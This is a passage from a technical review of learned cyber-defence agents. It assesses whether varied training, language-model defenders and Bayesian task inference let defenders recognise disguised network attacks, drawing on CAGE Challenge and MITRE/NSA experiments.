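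The experiment supports training defenders against several attackers rather than one. Galinkin and colleagues also report that defenders had some success against the type of attacker they had never faced. But the experiment provides little evidence about disguise. The attackers differ in their aims and the order of their moves, but both use the same actions, and the alerts detect those actions at the same rate. Galinkin and colleagues acknowledge that Yawning Titan makes it difficult to add attackers with different techniques. And since no defender had mastered the APT task, the experiment couldn't have shown whether disguise defeats a defender that has mastered its task.

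### One defender taught by two specialists

Another way to produce a general defender is to train specialists and have a single policy imitate them all. Farooq and Kunz (2025) did this with specialists against B-line and Meander, the two active attackers in CAGE Challenge 2, in *Combining Supervised and Reinforcement Learning to Build a Generic Defensive Cyber Agent*. They introduced the method earlier in *A Generic Blue Agent Training Framework for Autonomous Cyber Operations*, where they argued that several specialists deployed together might take conflicting actions.

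They trained one specialist against each attacker for 100,000 steps. They then ran each specialist against its own attacker and recorded 10,000 pairs of observations and actions. They shuffled the two sets together and trained a classifier to predict the specialist's action from the observation. They tried three classifiers: a standard neural network, a support vector machine (a simpler method that draws boundaries between classes), and a network that first compresses the observation from 52 numbers to 18.

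The comparison included specialists retrained against the other attacker, and controllers that pick the wrong specialist a fixed percentage of the time. Each defender played 100 episodes of 100 steps against each attacker. Most of the defenders also played on two altered networks. In the first, two workstations moved into the server group. In the second, the attacker's entry point moved there, which brought it closer to the critical server but made B-line's knowledge of the network wrong. The table sums each defender's average scores against the two attackers.

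| Defender | Training network | Workstations moved | Entry point moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-line specialist | −140.9 | −148.0 | −133.3 |
| Meander specialist | −123.0 | −132.0 | −136.6 |
| B-line specialist, retrained on Meander | −151.3 | not reported | not reported |
| Meander specialist, retrained on B-line | −198.8 | not reported | not reported |
| Controller with 5% errors | −117.6 | −120.1 | −131.7 |
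| Controller with 20% errors | −127.4 | −130.5 | −139.9 |
| Imitator, standard network | −117.7 | −122.2 | −131.1 |
| Imitator, support vector machine | −124.6 | −119.0 | −117.6 |
| Imitator, compressed observations | −110.9 | −116.5 | −123.2 |

The imitator with compressed observations did best on the training network and on the first altered network, and the support vector machine did best on the second altered network. Many of the differences were not statistically significant. On the training network, for example, the best imitator was not significantly better than the B-line specialist against B-line. Its advantage is that a single policy nearly matches both specialists.

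Both specialists had worse totals after retraining than before, and Farooq and Kunz conclude that they forgot their first attacker while learning the second. This qualifies the second premise of the argument from variety, because a defender that faces varied attackers one after another may not retain what it learned from each. Potteiger and colleagues avoided most of this loss by mixing old and new attackers during retraining.

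All the defenders in the table are rather weak. KEEP's scores against the same two attackers in Potteiger and colleagues' tests add up to −31.7, so the imitators might have had less room to improve on better specialists. More importantly, the imitators' training included both attackers. The experiment shows that one policy can learn two tasks and keep some of that skill on a slightly different network, but it doesn't show that the policy can handle an unfamiliar attacker.

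The same is true of the later version in Farooq's *Adaptive Cyber Defense Through Hybrid Learning* (2025). This time the general defender imitated only the best 5% of the specialists' 2,000 training episodes. It outperformed both an imitator trained on all the episodes and a controller that always identified the attacker correctly. The controller's specialists had probably trained by reinforcement learning alone. If so, the imitator beat the controller because it had better examples to copy, rather than because generalising is better than recognising the attacker. Specialists did badly against the attacker they hadn't trained on, as McFadden and colleagues also found. Farooq acknowledges that the experiments cover only the B-line and Meander attackers, and that the defender has yet to be tested against entirely new ones.

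### Language-model defenders

Large language models have a different kind of breadth, which comes from training on text about a wide range of attacks and networks. They can defend a simulated network without any practice in the simulator. If varied training alone taught a defender to recognise disguised attacks, these models should be hard to fool.

Some evidence comes from detectors that search code for flaws. *AttackonCTF* (2026) tested such detectors on hardware designs that had been rewritten without changing what they do. One language-model detector's detection rate fell from 77.1% to 48.9%. Its accuracy fell much further, from 69.2% to 15.3%, because it also reported more flaws that weren't there. The paper concludes that the models respond to differences in the text instead of analysing security. The results fit this explanation, although rewriting may also make a design harder for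 anyone to analyse.

Böke (2025), in *Digital Camouflage*, tested three commercial models on 40 short functions, half of them vulnerable, and found that their scores dropped significantly after the functions were automatically rewritten. *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) covers more models and programming languages. Disguise usually reduced detection there too, but it sometimes made the flaws easier to find. All three studies are evidence against the idea that broad training reliably produces features that survive disguise. However, they concern code, and the models could not gather more evidence or take action.

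Breadth did help in one small test. *From Description to Detection* (2025) altered five messages in a mobile network by substituting look-alike characters. A conventional detector crashed because it couldn't encode them, while a language model classified all five correctly. Only two of the five belonged to attacks, so the result is weak evidence of how often the model would catch an altered attack. Cleaning up the input could also fix the conventional detector. Still, this disguise changes only an attack's form, and the model's wide experience of text helped it handle the change.

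In *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025) had several language models choose defensive actions in CAGE Challenge 4, and varied the attacker. One version of the attacker used only the stealthy method of finding out what a machine runs. A team of five defenders trained by reinforcement learning, based on KEEP, scored better than a team of five language models and chose its actions about 100 times faster.

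This comes closest to the test needed for the argument, but it has several weaknesses. Each experiment had only two episodes, too few to show reliably whether stealth made a difference. The stealthy method wasn't new to KEEP, because the standard attacker in CAGE Challenge 4 uses the stealthy and aggressive methods equally often. The language models saw only the current observation and their own last action, so they couldn't add up weak evidence over time, as a defender must to notice a slow attack. They were also mostly small models from 2024 and early 2025, far less capable than those available in late 2026.

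No published experiment seems to have measured how well a language-model defender that reliably stops an attack handles a disguised version that causes the same harm. Until someone does this, we won't know whether the breadth of language models makes them better at defending a network against disguised attacks.

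## The MITRE and NSA experiment in training on many tasks

In *Training RL Agents for Multi-Objective Network Defense Tasks* (2025), eight researchers at MITRE and one at the NSA trained network defenders on a broad set of tasks. The tasks had different networks, users, attackers and goals, and some involved disguise. A defender trained on this variety stopped attacks better than one trained on a single task, even when the varied tasks had not included the attack. The evidence about disguise is much weaker. The researchers also suggest that a defender could infer how its situation relates to tasks it has mastered, but they did not test this.

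### Open-ended learning

Open-ended learning trains an agent on a wide and changing range of tasks, in the hope that it will cope with tasks its designers didn't foresee. The group based its approach mainly on *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), in which Stooke and other researchers at DeepMind introduced XLand, a simulated 3D environment. A program generates XLand's worlds and games, giving a range of tasks that the researchers call "vast, diverse, and smooth", where smooth means that small changes lead from one task to another. The agents failed completely on only a small percentage of the tasks held back from training, and those tasks were also impossible for humans.

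Molina-Markham and two colleagues had argued in *Network Defense is Not a Game* that no single game with simple rules can represent network defence, because the problem changes over time. A 2023 conference poster, *Poster: Generating Experiences for Autonomous Network Defense*, then hypothesised that open-ended learning could make reinforcement learning practical for defending networks, and gave preliminary results from a second version of the group's simulator, FARLAND. The 2025 paper is the full account, and in it the researchers stress that an adversary controls part of a network defender's task.

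### Tasks as network dynamics and goals

The researchers define a task as a pair (N, G), where N is the network dynamics and G is the defender's goals. N has four parts:

- I, the initial network, including its machines, connections and software, and which machines the attacker already controls;
- a set of policies for ordinary users;
- a set of policies for attackers;
- f, a function that turns the defender's abstract actions into actions on particular machines.

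The task universe contains every pairing of dynamics from a chosen set 𝒩 with goals from a chosen set 𝒢. Disguising an attack changes only the attacker's policy. The researchers want a defender that performs well on "most tasks", which is closer to good average performance than to a worst-case guarantee.

Writing a separate reward function for every goal would take too long, so they describe goals in the Planning Domain Definition Language, a standard notation for planning problems. Each goal has a condition g, which is true or false at the end of the episode, and a penalty x to keep small. The reward is

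r = ½e^(−x²) + ½ if g is true, and r = ½e^(−x²) if it is false.

In one example, g requires the defender to trick an active attacker into declaring victory without having compromised anything real, or to do nothing if there is no active attacker. The penalty adds the number of defensive actions, divided by the number of steps the defender must survive, to the share of service events that went badly. A defender that acts on 10 of 100 steps while a fifth of service events go badly has x = 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. It earns about 0.96 if it meets the condition and 0.46 if it doesn't. A defender that fails the condition earns only 0.5 even with no penalty, so success always earns more than failure.

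The universe has 43 combinations of goal and penalty. In the simplest, the defender only has to react to an active attacker. Twenty more train it to use five kinds of action, each with four versions of the penalty, and another 20 repeat these but also require that nothing real is compromised. The last two require the defender to deceive the attacker.

The researchers also describe a reward that adds a point for a win, subtracts one for a loss, and adjusts for service quality and unnecessary actions. They don't make clear which results use which formula. Under either formula, an average reward of 0.75 does not mean the defender stopped 75% of attacks. Against some attackers, isolating the compromised machines doesn't count as a win, because the defender has to lure the attacker to a fake target.

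### Keeping observations and actions consistent

A defender can't apply what it learned in one task to another if its observations and actions change meaning. If action 57 disconnects a web server in one network and a printer in another, learning when to use it in the first network doesn't help in the second. The defenders that Wolk and colleagues tested had this problem when two servers swapped places.

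The researchers therefore gave every task the same observations and actions. The defender receives 15 numbers, including counts of searches for valuable data, active and passive scans, and successful and failed connections of several kinds. Most of the counts cover the time since the defender's last action. Other counts show how often it has isolated or moved machines, and one number summarises quality of service. The researchers scaled the numbers to the size of the network and the length of the episode, so that a high value means much the same in a small network as in a large one.

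Keeping the actions consistent was harder, because the number of possible actions grows with the network. With 200 machines, the defender has about 3,000 host-specific actions, or roughly 15 per machine. The researchers replaced these with five abstract ones:

- isolate a protected machine;
- isolate a suspicious machine;
- move a protected machine;
- reimage a suspicious machine;
- move a suspicious machine into a decoy network.

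When the defender chooses an action that doesn't name a machine, f picks the machine using hand-written rules based on the state of the network. In a comparison where only the available actions differed, learning stagnated with the host-specific actions. The researchers also removed actions that were currently impossible, as Hicks and colleagues recommend.

But these simplifications may make disguise easier. The policy decides whether to isolate a suspicious machine, but f selects the machine. If an attacker makes a harmless machine look more suspicious than the compromised one, f may select the harmless one, and the policy has no action for choosing a different machine. Hicks and colleagues, including Ridley, the NSA author of the 2025 paper, warn that coarse actions can leave a defender unable to make useful decisions.

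The observations also leave out useful evidence. Network-wide totals don't show whether 60 unusual events came from one account or from 60. The defender may also have had no memory, since the published settings list only ordinary fully connected layers, and most of the counts reset after each action. Without memory, it would be vulnerable to an attack spread out over time.

### Dynamic task selection

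During training, the researchers varied the tasks in six ways:

| What varied | Details |
|---|---|
| Network size | Number of machines and of subnetworks |
| Initial compromise | Number of machines the attacker controls at the start |
| Attacker's aim | Data theft, ransomware, denial of service, or distributed denial of service |
| Departure from the attacker's usual behaviour | Time between attack actions, and amount of ordinary-looking activity mixed in |
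| Length | Number of steps the defender must survive |
| Defender's goal | One of the 43 combinations of goal and penalty |

The fourth row contains the two disguise settings, which affect how likely the attacker is to choose each action. They correspond to two of the four kinds of disguise described earlier. Neither gives the attacker a different procedure for the same technique.

*Dynamic task selection* adjusts the difficulty to the defender's performance. Training moves up to larger networks and more varied behaviour when the defender's average score reaches a threshold, and moves back down if the score falls too low. At each level of difficulty, the program draws each setting from a range between its easiest value and the maximum for that level. Training therefore still includes easy tasks, which may help the defender retain what it learned from them.

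The researchers compared this method with two others. The first chose settings uniformly at random, which mostly produced tasks of medium difficulty. The second made one small change each time the defender mastered a task. This gave higher average rewards, but the defender was unlikely to reach the hardest tasks. With the same amount of computing, defenders trained with the difficulty-based method mastered harder tasks with larger networks. Average rewards during training can therefore be misleading when defenders train on tasks of different difficulty.

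The order of the goals also mattered. Training on the 43 combinations from easy to hard gave an average reward of 0.75, and the attacker achieved a real compromise in 10% of episodes. In the reverse order, the defender failed to progress. Training on several versions of a goal in turn gave a 26% higher average reward than using only the version with the hardest penalty.

Starting training with only episodes in which the attacker was inactive could ruin it, because the policy the defender learned didn't carry over to active attackers. Spreading these episodes throughout training improved the average reward by 10–15%. A defender still needs some of them, because it also has to learn when to leave the network alone.

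### Varied training compared with a fixed task

The main comparison is between two defenders trained for 5 million steps. One trained throughout on a single task representative of the final test, while the other used dynamic task selection. The researchers tested both for 100 episodes in a network of 200 machines. In each episode, the defender had to stop one of several attacks while maintaining a minimum quality of service.

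At the highest difficulty, the defender with varied training was better at stopping attacks, but the defender trained on the fixed task kept better service when no attack was under way. The researchers show the sizes of these differences only in plots. They do not report the number of training runs behind the comparison or any confidence intervals, both of which Hicks and colleagues later called for.

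The loss of service matters because real networks spend most of their time without an active attack. Suppose varied training improves a defender's score by 0.20 during attacks and lowers it by 0.02 at other times. The training is then worthwhile only if attacks are under way more than about 9% of the time (0.02/0.22). An organisation that considers a successful attack far worse than an interruption would accept a lower percentage, but it would need to know both score changes to decide.

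The loss of service also makes the better protection harder to interpret. A defender that isolates machines more readily will usually stop more attacks and disrupt more harmless activity, even if it is no better at telling them apart. The defender with varied training may have learned to recognise attacks better, or it may just have acted more often. The researchers could find out by comparing how often each defender stops attacks when both cause the same disruption in quiet periods.

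In the most interesting test, the varied training excluded denial-of-service attacks, which overload a service so that its users can't reach it. The resulting defender still did better than a specialist trained only on those attacks.

This is good evidence that varied training can be more useful than practice on the test task alone. But it doesn't show that the variety of attacks was responsible, because the specialist also had to start with a hard task. If it almost always failed at first, a reward given only at the end of an episode would have taught it little. The defender with varied training could start on small networks and move to larger ones. The group's comparison of task-selection methods suggests that this progression matters a lot. A useful test would be to train a third defender only on denial of service, but on gradually larger networks. If it matched the defender with varied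 training, the gain would come from the gradual increase in difficulty.

The specialist's poor result also suggests that it hadn't mastered its own task after 5 million steps. A stronger specialist, perhaps one trained for longer, would have been a harder test for the varied defender.

### How unfamiliar the withheld attack was

The researchers describe the withheld attack as denial of service "with a single flooding attacker". Their full set of tasks also includes distributed denial of service, in which several machines flood the target at once. They say the varied training in this test included data theft and ransomware, but don't say whether it included the distributed attack. The wording suggests that it did, since they would have little reason to specify a single attacker if they had left out all flooding attacks.

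If so, the withheld attack closely resembled one the defender had already trained on. Both kinds of flooding should increase failed connections and reduce quality of service, so the 15 numbers would change in similar ways. The single-source version may even be easier to stop, because isolating one suspicious machine could end it. The defender would then have generalised from many flooding machines to one, which is useful but much less impressive than handling an unfamiliar kind of attack.

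If the training left out both kinds of flooding, the defender generalised from theft and ransomware to an attack with a different aim. Even then, the abstract actions would have helped, because a policy that moves the suspicious machine into a decoy network whenever the counts look abnormal might work against flooding without identifying it. Such a policy might satisfy an organisation, but its success would depend on f choosing the right machine.

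To separate the two cases, researchers could train one defender with the distributed attack and another without it, then test both on the single-source version. Whatever that test showed, the MITRE and NSA experiment doesn't establish that a defender can resist disguised attacks, because a flood isn't a disguised version of data theft or ransomware.

### The disguise experiment

The group also trained two defenders against data theft. One faced the ordinary attack throughout. The other trained with dynamic task selection against an attacker that, with some probability, inserted actions typical of ordinary users between the steps of the theft. This attacker gradually moved further from its original behaviour during training.

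The two defenders performed similarly during training, even though the second ended up facing a more sophisticated attacker. The researchers therefore present this as a step towards defenders that resist disguised attacks.

The result shows that a defender can learn to cope with some disguise if the difficulty increases gradually. At the levels the defender reached, the 15 numbers apparently still contained enough evidence for it to earn about as much reward as one facing the plain attack. This is encouraging because Molina-Markham, Miniter and colleagues (2021) had failed to train a defender against a disguised theft. But the simulator, actions and training method had all changed since then, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped.

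However, the two training curves come from different defenders facing different attackers. Testing resistance to disguise would require running both defenders against the same attacks, including disguises that neither had met:

| Defender | Plain theft | Disguise used in training | Unfamiliar disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on plain theft | Training curve | Not reported | Not reported |
| Trained on increasingly disguised theft | No separate result | Training curve | Not reported |

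The missing result in the first row would show how much the disguise worsens the performance of a defender that has mastered the plain attack. If that defender still did well, the disguise was weak and training against it may have been unnecessary. A poor result would mean that the second defender's training was valuable.

The last column matters most for generalisation. A defender trained against inserted activity might still fail if the attacker changed procedures. The researchers could have tested this without a new simulator, for example by training a defender only with inserted activity and testing it with longer gaps between attack actions. That test would still measure average performance over the chosen disguises rather than robustness.

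The researchers planned to run the denial-of-service test at several levels of departure from the attacker's usual behaviour. Results for each level would have shown how the defender coped as an unfamiliar attack became more disguised. But they didn't report the results by level, and the attack was new to the defender even without disguise.

Inserted actions also slow the attack down. An attacker that spends half its actions imitating users needs about twice as many actions to steal the same data. If the episode ends too soon, the defender may score well because the attacker ran out of time. The group defines the number of steps to survive as an upper bound on what an unopposed attacker needs, which should prevent this if they adjusted it for the disguise. But they don't report how often the disguised attack succeeded against no defence, so we can't be certain that it met the condition of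 doing the same harm about as reliably as the undisguised attack.

### The group's stated limits and hypothesis

Molina-Markham and the other researchers hope for defenders that can cope "to a degree" with changes in an attacker's procedures. They don't consider their set of network dynamics vast, and want to add many more tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs) from the ATT&CK catalogue and richer ways of imitating ordinary users. They also leave open how best to choose tasks for training and testing defenders against adversaries.

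They believe that training on a broader set of tasks is not enough to protect a learned defender. They propose combining dynamic task selection with learning methods that use probabilistic inference to relate the current task to tasks the defender has mastered. They hypothesise that this could reduce some forms of manipulation "where an adversary obfuscates a well-known TTP to avoid detection".

The idea follows from their approach, because varied training gives the defender a set of mastered tasks, and consistent observations and actions let it compare a new situation with them. If the defender inferred that a puzzling mixture of connections was probably a known theft with extra activity added, it could use the response it had already learned.

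But the hypothesis shares the approach's weaknesses. The defender would have to infer the task from the evidence that remains after disguise, and 15 network-wide totals may not be enough. Even if it identified the theft, it could still isolate the wrong machine. The researchers expect only to "minimize some forms" of manipulation, which allows for such failures. They said in 2025 that they were investigating the idea, but they seem to have published no test of it since.

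### Later work by the group

The group's next published project, *Toward World Models for Network Defense* (2026), concerns the realism of the simulated network. Molina-Markham and colleagues further trained existing language models, such as Meta's Llama 3.2 and Google's Gemma 3, on data from emulated networks. A *world model* is a learned simulator that generates an environment's responses. Theirs generates the actions of computer users and the traces those actions leave, such as security logs. FARLAND then uses logical rules to check that the actions and traces are consistent.

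They report that the generated behaviour resembles realistic activity they had observed before, even in new network configurations, and that its traces are logically consistent. They are now comparing defenders trained with these models to those trained on FARLAND's simpler traffic, but have not yet reported which perform better.

More realistic simulated users could make tests of disguised attacks more informative. An attacker hides among ordinary users, so if the simulated users are too predictable, even a good disguise may stand out, and a defender may learn to detect it from clues that a real network wouldn't provide. Realistic disguises also depend on how the simulated attacker chooses its actions.

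Du and Kiekintveld instead have their defender learn its own world model, along with a model of its opponent. They repeated the training from five random starting points to measure how much the results varied. Potteiger, who worked on both of the MITRE group's papers, has also studied how a defender can detect that a situation lies outside its training. The programme of HoTSoS (2026), a security symposium held in April, lists a talk on that subject by Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos.

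## Recognising a disguised attack as one already mastered

The MITRE and NSA hypothesis relies on *task inference*, estimating from observations which known task, or mixture of tasks, the current situation resembles. A defender that has mastered defending against data theft and flooding would consider each attack, along with ordinary use, as a possible explanation for what it observes. Researchers have developed several task-inference methods for robots and games, and some network defenders already use simple versions.

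### Bayesian updating over known tasks

Suppose the defender gives each known task k a probability b(k). It takes an action a and then receives an observation o. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

b′(k) = b(k) P(o | k, a) / Σⱼ b(j) P(o | j, a)

The numerator is large if task k was already plausible and tends to produce that observation. The denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. The action matters because the defender's behaviour changes the evidence. After the defender disconnects a machine, alerts from that machine stop whether or not there was an attack, so the silence shouldn't make ordinary use seem more likely.

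With only two tasks, odds are easier to work with. Each observation multiplies the odds of an attack by the ratio P(o | attack)/P(o | ordinary use). Taking natural logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, with evidence measured in *nats*. One nat in favour of an attack multiplies its odds by about 2.7.

The calculation can use only the evidence that reaches the defender. As Nadeem and colleagues point out, nobody can use alerts to reconstruct actions that didn't trigger any. The calculation also compares only the tasks on the defender's list, so it can rank one of them highest even if they all fit the evidence badly.

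### A warning event that becomes rarer

Suppose a warning event, such as an unexpected remote session, occurs with probability 0.5 per step during a known attack and 0.1 per step during ordinary use. Suppose also that the steps are independent and the odds of an attack start at 1 to 99. The defender then needs ln 99, or about 4.6 nats, of evidence to reach even odds.

A step with the event adds ln(0.5/0.1) = 1.61 nats, and a step without it subtracts ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.59. During the plain attack, the average gain is 0.5 × 1.61 − 0.5 × 0.59 = 0.51 nats per step, so the defender reaches even odds in about nine steps.

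Suppose the attacker disguises the attack so the event occurs in only a quarter of the steps. That is still 2.5 times as often as in ordinary use, but the average evidence is 0.25 × 1.61 − 0.75 × 0.59 = −0.04 nats per step. The defender is looking for an attack that would produce twice as many events, so ordinary use fits slightly better. At that average, the odds of an attack fall to about 1 to 680 after 50 steps. Any event rate below about 0.27 lowers the odds on average, so the attacker doesn't have to come close to the ordinary rate of 0.1.

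If the defender also has a model of the 0.25 version, each event adds 0.92 nats of evidence for an attack and each step without one subtracts 0.18. The evidence grows by an average of 0.09 nats per step, so reaching even odds takes about 50 steps. Task inference therefore helps if the defender's model covers the disguise and enough time remains to act. In Du and Kiekintveld's test network, where the defender acts every five seconds, 50 steps would take about four minutes, or half an episode.

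These are averages, and individual attacks vary a lot. With the right model, about 15% of disguised attacks are above even odds after 25 steps, while about 15% are still below even odds after 100 steps.

If missing an attack is ten times as bad as isolating a healthy machine, the defender should act once the odds of an attack reach 1 to 10, rather than wait for even odds. Reaching those odds takes about 25 steps against the disguised attack.

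Covering more disguises adds relatively few steps in this example, because the number of steps grows with the logarithm of the number of variants. If ten equally likely variants share the original 1% probability, each starts at 0.1%, and recognising the 0.25 version takes at most about 75 steps with average evidence at each step. With 1,000 variants, it takes at most about 124. The harder problem is producing a reasonably accurate model of each disguise.

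### Controllers that choose a specialist

The simplest design stores several specialist policies, each trained on one task. A controller estimates which task is present, and the matching specialist chooses the action. This design is appealing because, as Kiely and colleagues explain, a single policy trained against every attacker usually performs worse against each one than a specialist would.

*Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (Foley, Hicks and colleagues, 2022) describes the defender that won the first CAGE Challenge. It had one specialist for the scripted attacker B-line and another for Meander. The team then used reinforcement learning to train a controller that chooses a specialist at every step, with the attacker picked at random for each training episode. The table compares this controller with its specialists and with two artificial controllers.

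| Defender | B-line | Meander | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-line specialist | −10.80 | −61.05 | −35.93 |
| Meander specialist | −38.52 | −7.06 | −22.79 |
| Learned controller | −11.01 | −5.84 | −8.43 |
| Controller that knows the attacker | −10.70 | −6.12 | −8.41 |
| Random choice of specialist | −41.68 | −33.52 | −37.60 |

On average, the learned controller did far better than either specialist, and about as well as the controller that knew the attacker's identity. The B-line specialist was still slightly better against B-line. Choosing a specialist at random was worse on average than always using either one, so the benefit came from choosing well between them.

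*Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (Foley, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tests two new controllers for CAGE Challenge 2. One follows a rule that it faces Meander if the attacker scans two different machines within the first four steps, and otherwise faces B-line or an ordinary user. The other, a *bandit* controller, learns which guess has worked best after each four-step sequence of observations, so it has no basis for a guess when a sequence is new. Both controllers decide once, at the fourth step, and both identified the two attackers correctly every time in 1,000 test episodes.

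The older type of learned controller was much less accurate. During the first four steps, it chose the matching specialist 76.8% of the time against B-line and never against Meander. Over 100 steps, it did so 30.3% of the time against B-line and 42.9% against Meander.

Yet the bandit controller's perfect recognition improved the defence only a little. With the same pair of specialists and 100-step episodes, it scored −13.5 against B-line and −17.3 against Meander, compared with −15.0 and −19.3 for the learned controller. Using the B-line specialist against Meander for the whole episode would have scored about −145. The learned controller must therefore have made most of its "wrong" choices when they did little harm. It may have learned to pick the specialist that suited the condition of the network rather than to identify the attacker.

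The competition results also suggest that recognising the attacker helped fairly little in CAGE Challenge 2. The CardiffUni entry, which used a rule to choose between specialists, won with a total of −54.57, and Foley's team took third, fourth and fifth place. But Wolk and colleagues took second place with an entry that chose each action by a vote among many policies and never identified the attacker. It scored −57.14 in their own tests. They then trained a defender with no false or missing alerts and assumed that it would always use the right specialist. This defender, which they did little to tune, scored −54.73, only 2.4 points better than the vote.

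The "hierarchical" class of entries, which Kiely and colleagues judged the most capable, also covers more than attacker recognition. It apparently includes another entry by Wolk and colleagues, which came fourteenth and used one policy to choose an action and another to choose its target.

A controller can also recognise the attacker and still fail because the specialist's response no longer suits the network. *Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using Causal Modeling and Tree Search* (2024) reports that the CardiffUni method's performance fell drastically when the network's layout changed. A defender that used a model of the network to search for its next action coped with changes within each group of machines. Improving the specialists may matter more than improving recognition. In *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model* (2025), a new training method beat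 the CardiffUni method at most episode lengths, especially against Meander.

### Bayesian policy reuse

Rosman, Hawasly and Ramamoorthy introduced a more general method in *Bayesian Policy Reuse* (2015). They observed that the best policy for one task often works well on similar tasks, so an agent facing an unfamiliar task may do well with an old policy if it can work out which known tasks the new one resembles.

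The agent stores a library of policies and two models, which it learns in advance by trying the policies on the known tasks. In the notation of *Efficient Bayesian Policy Reuse with a Scalable Observation Model* (2022), the *observation model* P(σ | τ, π) gives the probability of receiving a signal σ when policy π runs on task τ. The *performance model* P(U | τ, π) gives the probability of each possible result U. The agent then repeats four steps:

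1. Begin with a belief β(τ), a probability for each known task.
2. Use the belief and the performance model to choose a policy.
3. Run the policy and record the signal σ.
4. Multiply each β(τ) by P(σ | τ, π), then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to one.

The method chooses a policy by how likely it is to improve on the best result the agent currently expects, rather than by its average result under the agent's current belief. The agent can therefore try a policy that might be very good even if its average is unremarkable, and it also learns more about the task from the result.

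The method partly suits disguised attacks, because the response that worked against the plain attack will often still work. But the agent judges similarity by the signal σ, which disguise can change. If σ counts scans and logins, a disguised theft may look more like a backup than like the theft the defender has mastered. If σ measures harm, it is harder to disguise, but the defender may receive it only after the damage is done. The basic method also runs a policy for a whole episode before updating its belief, whereas a network defender would need to update during the intrusion.

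### Inferring a hidden task variable

Both of these designs need a list of known tasks. *Meta-reinforcement learning* trains an agent on many tasks so that it learns to adapt to a new one, and some versions describe the task with a hidden variable z, a short list of numbers. In these versions, the agent stores an *encoder*, a neural network that estimates z from recent experience, and a single policy for all tasks, which chooses an action from the current observation and z.

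PEARL, which Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2019, represents its uncertainty about z as a probability distribution. It draws one value of z from the distribution, acts for an episode as if that value were correct, then updates the distribution from what happened. Early guesses vary, so the agent explores, and the guesses settle down as evidence accumulates. An intruder could do a lot of damage while the defender acts on a bad guess. PEARL's encoder also ignores the order of past events, and that order can be important evidence when the defender sees only part of what is happening in the network.

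In VariBAD, which Zintgraf and colleagues introduced soon afterwards, the encoder has a memory and updates its estimate after every step. During training, a second network predicts past and future observations and rewards from the estimate, which teaches the encoder to keep the information that distinguishes the tasks. The policy receives the whole estimate, including its uncertainty, so it can learn to gather information while the uncertainty is high and act decisively once it falls.

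A continuous variable could help a defender recognise disguised attacks. If the defender had trained on attacks with event rates between 0.1 and 0.5, it might correctly place an attack with a rate of 0.25 without a separate model for it. But the encoder learns only about the kinds of variation in its training tasks, a weakness shared by other training on varied tasks. The original experiments with PEARL and VariBAD used simulated robots and other simple environments, where nothing was trying to mislead the encoder.

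### Inferring the attacker's type and actions

The opponent model in Du and Kiekintveld's defender is similar. An encoder reads a short history of the defender's observations and actions and summarises the attacker's behaviour as a list of numbers for the policy to use. The encoder learns to predict the attacker's next action and target. The test network supplies the correct answers during training, and the defender doesn't need them afterwards.

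Du and Kiekintveld tested two scripted attackers. The "Avoidant" attacker withdraws from a machine at the first sign of a decoy, while the "Enticed" attacker tolerates such signs if the target looks valuable. The encoder's summaries of the two attackers formed clearly separate groups, although it had not been given their types. When the researchers removed the opponent model from a simplified version of the defender, its average loss rose from 62 to 78 points against Avoidant and from 48 to 58 against Enticed. With five training runs per version, the standard errors of these differences are roughly nine and eight points, so the evidence that the opponent model helps is only suggestive. The researchers say they have not shown that their defender can handle new types of attacker or attackers that learn.

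In *Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents*, Samaddar, Neema and colleagues (2026) infer the attacker's individual actions in CAGE Challenge 2. One neural network takes two successive observations and the defender's own action, and outputs a hidden attacker action that would explain the change. A second network checks this output by using it to predict the later observation. A third, trained with the true actions from the simulator, converts the hidden action into a named action and target.

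The system identified the action and the exact machine 95% of the time for B-line and 78% for Meander. When it had to identify only the part of the network, it was more than 95% accurate for both. But the simulator shows the defender which machines the attacker has scanned or exploited, so the task is far easier than it would be with real sensors and a disguised attack. Samaddar and colleagues have not yet used the predictions to train a better defender.

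To cover many variants, *Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning based Topology-Agnostic Defense for Virtual Power Plants* (2026) describes each attacker by five parameters, including its type, and uses a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that lets evidence about one attacker change the belief about similar ones. A defender could then learn something about a variant it had never listed. This should work well if small changes in the parameters produce small changes in the evidence. It would work less well against an exploit like the one that defeated KEEP, which gave the attacker the same access as before but was much harder to detect.

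### Attackers that change course

Bayes' rule as written above assumes that the task stays the same, so a patient attacker can delay detection by first behaving like an ordinary user. In the worked example, each step of ordinary use provides an average of 0.37 nats of evidence against an attack. If an intruder does this for 100 steps and then begins the plain attack, the defender will need about 81 more steps to reach even odds, instead of nine.

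The defender can avoid this by assuming that the task might change at any time. If it allows a 0.1% chance at each step that an attack is beginning, its estimated odds of an attack can't fall much below 1 to 1,000, however long the quiet period lasts. It would then recognise the plain attack within about 14 steps, given an average amount of evidence per step.

*ADAPTD* (2026) uses a standard method, the forward algorithm, to estimate how far an attacker has progressed through a network. This requires combining alerts from several parts of the network, which the paper says can be difficult in real systems. *Amplitude-Belief Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Cyber Defense in Partially Observable V2X Networks* (2026), which concerns connected vehicles, models the attacker's hidden intent as changing in response to the defence. That intent can be benign, probing, attacking or evasive, so the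 defender can in principle infer that an attacker has gone quiet to avoid notice.

An attacker that changes strategy can also mislead a controller that commits early to one identification of the attacker. In *Designing Robust Cyber-Defense Agents with Evolving Behavior Trees*, Potteiger, Samaddar and colleagues (2024) built RedSwitch, an attacker that starts as Meander and changes to B-line at a random time. They reasoned that an intruder may explore a network before attacking it more directly. Their defender can re-identify the attacker's strategy during the episode, and it scored 39% better on average than a leading earlier method. This result supports updating the identification throughout the episode, although RedSwitch only combines two familiar attackers and doesn't disguise either.

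### Imitating a different attack

So far the attacker has tried to look like an ordinary user. It could instead imitate a different attack that the defender has mastered, to trigger the wrong response. A defender without task inference does not choose between responses this way, so the attacker cannot exploit that choice. Recognising attacks can therefore remove one weakness but introduce another.

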